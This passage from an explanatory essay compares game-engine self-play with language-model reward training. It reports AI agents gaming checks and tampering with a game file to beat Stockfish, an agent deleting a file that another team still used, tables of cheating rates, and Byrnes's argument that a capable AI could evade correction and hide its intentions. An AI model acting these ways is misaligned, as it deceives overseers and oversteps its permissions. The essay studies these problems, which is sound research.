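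Voting works better when the model is usually right, but it can tolerate many wrong votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that wrong votes matter most when the errors across a batch of problems have something in common, because shared errors add up. Unrelated errors push the model in different directions and can largely cancel out, like the errors in a balanced Go playout policy.

Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, also has a model invent its own tasks, but gets the answers by running code. The model writes a short program and an input, the computer runs the program, and the model later has to predict the output. In other tasks it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. This method is much closer to self-play in Go than majority voting is, because the model chooses the problems but has no influence over the correct answers.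 The model can still fail to generate whole types of problem, as KataGo's self-play missed the rings.

### Gaming the check

A model can also pass a check without doing the task, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with two simple programming tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on cheating by AI agents, describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious kinds of misbehavior.

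A flaw in a check does harm only if the model exploits it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A stronger model may therefore exploit a check that seemed safe with a weaker one.

Even chess, whose rules have no flaw, has this problem when the model can reach the computer that runs the game and exploit a flaw in the program that records the result. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to beat Stockfish. The model won no games normally, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board.

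Cheating is hard to measure because the people or models looking for it can miss it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, gets around this by planting loopholes in tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The security company Gray Swan began publishing regular measurements in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the rates for the 20 models it tested, including several that InternetUA reported:

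| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates measure behavior and can't show what caused it. Developers train their models differently, and the test also counts behavior other than gaming a score. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

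How often models cheat also depends on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. These results involved no further training, so a low rate of cheating in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

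### Written criteria for tasks without a check

No program can check whether an essay is good or whether advice suits the person asking. Developers increasingly use rubrics for such tasks, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for the correct dose and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10.

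Specific questions like these are easier to judge than overall quality, and people can see why an answer scored well. But the grader can still make mistakes, and an answer loses no points for faults the rubric doesn't cover. Shannon's evaluation function had the same weakness, since its terms were sensible but incomplete.

Rubrics seem to work best alongside checked rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

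Ordinary reward models also do better in this role than DeepSeek's experience might suggest. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts with each kind of reward. Training on chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. Training on both kinds of question with one reward model kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks.

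This fits the view that much of the training brings out abilities the base model already has, and even an imperfect reward can do that. But 5,000 prompts is a small amount of training, and reward hacking usually gets worse as training continues. DeepSeek had limited its use of preference rewards to a few hundred steps for this reason, and described large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable check as an open problem.

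## Does the lesson of game engines carry over to language models?

Most of what people ask language models to do can't be checked mechanically. Several researchers use the example of game engines to argue that human judgment will hold language models back on these tasks. Their argument is convincing where people can miss a wrong answer. It is weaker where people's reactions are part of the goal, and self-play without human data does badly in some cooperative games.

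### AlphaGo trained on people's opinions

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, imagines training AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People would compare pairs of Go positions and choose the one they liked better. After about 100,000 comparisons, the developers would fit a reward model to these choices and train AlphaGo to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy predicts that this "would not have led anywhere too interesting", for two reasons.

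The first is that people can misjudge who is winning when they look at a position. The second, which he considers much worse, is that training would soon find positions that were unlike any in the comparisons but that the reward model happened to score highly. He sees the same problem in language models, which may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the language model then finds others, so they have to stop training it after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

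Karpathy did not run the experiment, and the nearest evidence from games is mixed. Gomboc and colleagues tuned the chess program Crafty to match experts' assessments of positions, and it played at roughly its normal strength, so human opinions can make an engine quite strong. But Crafty had only eleven adjustable weights. A large neural network can go wrong in many more ways, as the attack on KataGo showed. Karpathy is probably right that 100,000 opinions would not have produced a superhuman Go player, though they might have produced a decent one.

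Karpathy also wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown AlphaGo-style training of a language model at scale on open-ended problems, because tasks such as summarizing an article or telling a joke have no objective reward. Rewards based on checking answers have since changed this for mathematics and code, though telling a joke still has no objective reward. Karpathy writes in his review of 2025 that training on these checked rewards led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

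### Judging an action beforehand or reporting its effect

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who proposed temporal difference learning, argue more generally against human "prejudgement". An expert prejudges an action by deciding whether it is good without seeing its consequences. They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. They want rewards to measure an action's consequences.

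People can still supply such rewards by reporting how an action affected them. These examples are based on Silver and Sutton's:

| Task | Judgment beforehand | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | An expert reads the recipe | The user says whether the cake tasted good |
| Headache treatment | An expert reviews the treatment | The user reports how much it still hurts |
| Spanish lessons | An expert assesses the teaching | The student takes an exam |

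Fan Hui called an exchange in AlphaGo's fifth game against Lee Sedol foolish, but AlphaGo won the game. A reward based on his opinion would have discouraged the exchange, while a reward based on the result would not have.

By this test, a chatbot's thumbs-up button can collect either kind of signal. A user gives a joke a thumbs-up after finding it funny, so that rating records the joke's effect, but a thumbs-up for medical advice is a prejudgment because the user hasn't followed the advice yet.

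### When people's approval is part of the aim

In Go, Black can still win even when every professional watching believes that White is ahead. But if the recipient of a condolence letter finds it cold, the letter has failed, and no later result can show that the recipient was mistaken. For this kind of task, the recipient's reaction is the closest thing to the result of a game, and a hired rater's reaction is only a prediction of it.

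Many requests mix the two. A patient who asks about a diagnosis wants an explanation that is both clear and true, but can judge only whether it is clear. If a single rating covers both, training can raise that rating by making the explanation clearer, more accurate or merely more reassuring.

Real consequences are also slow to arrive, whereas much of the advantage of self-play in games came from getting results quickly. Silver and Sutton's best example, DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, has the same advantage. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more, which a computer could check. A cake recipe can't be tested a hundred million times, and a new drug needs long trials. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay and suggest that it may slow AI self-improvement. Because of the delay, developers will also have far fewer measured consequences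 than quick human judgments for many tasks.

### Judging can be easier than doing

Even when people do judge beforehand, the limit is their ability to recognize good work, which may be well above their ability to produce it. Karpathy gives this as his favorite explanation of why RLHF helps at all. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick a good one from several.

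How much this helps depends on how often the judges are fooled. Suppose a model writes an excellent answer once in 100 attempts. A judge who always recognizes excellence will find at least one excellent answer in a batch of 100 about 63% of the time. If the judge also mistakes 5% of the other answers for excellent ones, the batch will contain on average one excellent answer and about five that only look excellent. Only about one in six approved answers is then excellent, and training on them makes both excellent answers and those that only look excellent more common.

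### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

A model can also surpass the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on games from Lichess, a chess server, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the board or the rules.

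The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time. At the normal setting, a model picks moves in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose that 40% of players find the right move in some position, while the other 60% split evenly among six mistakes. A model that copies these proportions plays the right move 40% of the time, while a model that always plays the most common move is right every time, because it effectively takes a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that copies the proportions exactly can't beat the best player it learned from, since it only matches the players' average.

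Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where the vote avoided a serious mistake. In 100 games played by the model limited to 1000, the low temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The vote fails when players share a mistake. If half of them make the same tempting capture, the model will make it every time. This may be why the model limited to 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from. In positions common enough to compare, players in the higher-rated collections chose less varied moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player this way. The explanation fits their results, but they tested only three rating limits, and their measure of move variety leaves out most middlegame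 positions.

A reward model can average out its judges' mistakes in the same way. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But adding judges doesn't help if they all prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. Zhang and colleagues say that their models removed errors but showed no evidence of producing ideas beyond those of human experts.

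### When weak judges mislead instead of limiting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect something worse than a ceiling. He imagines a version of AlphaZero that learns only by playing people hired online, from complete beginners to experts. It would learn to exploit their weaknesses rather than play like them, sometimes with strange strategies that none of them would have thought of.

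The people in this example are opponents, as KnightCap's were, so the rules decide who wins, and exploiting the opponents' weaknesses produces real wins. If these people judged positions instead, the program could earn a high reward by exploiting flaws in their judgment, even while losing. More training would then make it better at fooling them. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed signs of this, although their reward models lacked the information to check the answers.

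Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), argues that measured consequences can mislead too. He agrees with them that future systems will gain superhuman abilities by learning from experience, but he objects to their sketch of how to control such a system. In that sketch, a network would combine signals like heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward for a goal such as "improve my fitness", and the user's feedback would adjust the combination.

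Byrnes answers that a powerful enough agent could maximize the fitness signals by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. He compares this to a boat-racing program that collected points by driving in circles while on fire. If every combination of signals rewards something dangerous, letting the user choose among them does not help. He calls the set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit", though he notes that the plan is vague and he may have misread it.

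Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward when they see signs of harm, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals. They concede that this does not guarantee success. Byrnes agrees that such corrections work on today's systems, but he expects them to fail once an AI can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hide its intentions. He says that rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

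Game engines offer little evidence on that last disagreement. David Wu could retrain KataGo whenever someone found a weakness, and KataGo could not plan ways to avoid his corrections. The evidence for Byrnes's milder point is better, because o3 tampered with the board file when Palisade Research told it to beat Stockfish.

Byrnes also sees a benefit in human data. He thinks a current chatbot's kindness is fairly good evidence about its motives because most of its behavior comes from imitating human text. He would not trust the same behavior as evidence in an agent that had learned almost everything from rewards.

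### Diplomacy: playing well with people

Chess, Go and backgammon are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In theory, well-designed self-play in such games converges on a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent, provided the game is balanced. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) that this guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate, even with unlimited computing. A good move then depends on what the other players expect. Their clearest example is language, since programs that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

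In Diplomacy, seven players fight for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once, and attacks often need another player's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal through their moves. If one player supports an attack on one region but their ally attacks a different one, the support is wasted.

When a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three surviving players with 17, 12 and 5 centers would score 63%, 31% and 5%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

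*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, which learned by self-play without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the full game, it did much worse among unfamiliar players. One DORA averaged 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, while one SearchBot averaged only 1.1% against six DORAs. Even two separately trained versions of DORA were incompatible, with each scoring 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

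DORA had learned a strong way to play that worked only when the others played the same way. Bakhtin and colleagues' next program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for moving away from a model that imitated human players. It maximizes

expected score − λ × KL(program's policy, human-imitation policy)

which has the same form as the RLHF objective, with λ in place of β. Suppose people choose one order 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the rarer order would raise the expected score by 0.02. At λ = 0.1, the best policy chooses the rarer order 23% of the time. At λ = 0.01 it does so 65% of the time, and at λ = 0.001 almost always.

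Diplodocus used a range of λ values to model the other players, because some might be more predictable than others, and a low value to choose its own moves. It could therefore predict human-like behavior from the others while playing to win.

The researchers compared several ways of using human games. In this test, they drew all seven players at random from a mixed group of programs:

| Program | Use of human games in self-play | Average score |
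|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed source of suggested moves | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 28% |

Starting from human games helped only slightly, because self-play then drifted away from human conventions. Keeping self-play close to human play throughout training helped much more. Imitation alone was not enough, since an older program that only imitated people scored 6%. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier findings that imitation models play worse than the people they copy in chess, Go and Diplomacy, so Zhang and colleagues' chess result may not hold for stronger players.

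They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. A program trained to play the best response to a model of human players averaged 23%, too close to Diplodocus to tell which was stronger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

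The penalty kept Diplodocus's play and its predictions compatible with human players. In RLHF, the penalty protects against a faulty reward model, but Diplodocus did not need that protection because its reward was the real game score.

### Hanabi: partners with private codes

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to help each other build five stacks of cards in order. The maximum score is 25 points. Experienced players agree on conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal meaning.

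*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found that programs trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 points with their training partners, but only 2.52 with partners from separate training runs. One program used a color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

A simpler game from the same paper shows how this happens. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play partners settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Two strangers who have each settled on one of the nine at random will score 0.11 on average, because they have a one in nine chance of matching. If both chose the tenth lever, which stands out because its value is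 different, they would score 0.9 every time.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels equivalent choices for each player during training. In Hanabi this means shuffling the colors, which makes it hard for partners to develop a secret meaning for "blue". They tested it with 20 members of a board game club. People averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play program, even though the self-play program had averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies of the same design.

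Other-play used no human games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) compared several approaches by pairing each program with partners that imitated people, trained on more than 100,000 human games. These are some of the two-player results:

| Training | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A small sample | 2.12 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | A small sample | 12.76 |
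| Best response to an imitation model | A small sample | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation model | The full collection | 22.59 |

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method that trains a program to act on what hints literally reveal and to avoid arbitrary conventions. It beat every method that had only the small sample, including the kind of penalty that worked well in Diplomacy. Training on the full collection of human data did slightly better, but the comparison favors that approach because the test partners came from the same games. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that even self-play can produce programs that cooperate with separately trained partners, if the programs represent the game suitably.

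Cooperation does not always require human data. Off-belief learning works without it in Hanabi because the rules give every hint a literal meaning that strangers share. But English words mean what they do only because people use them that way, so self-play from random weights would not teach a program English.
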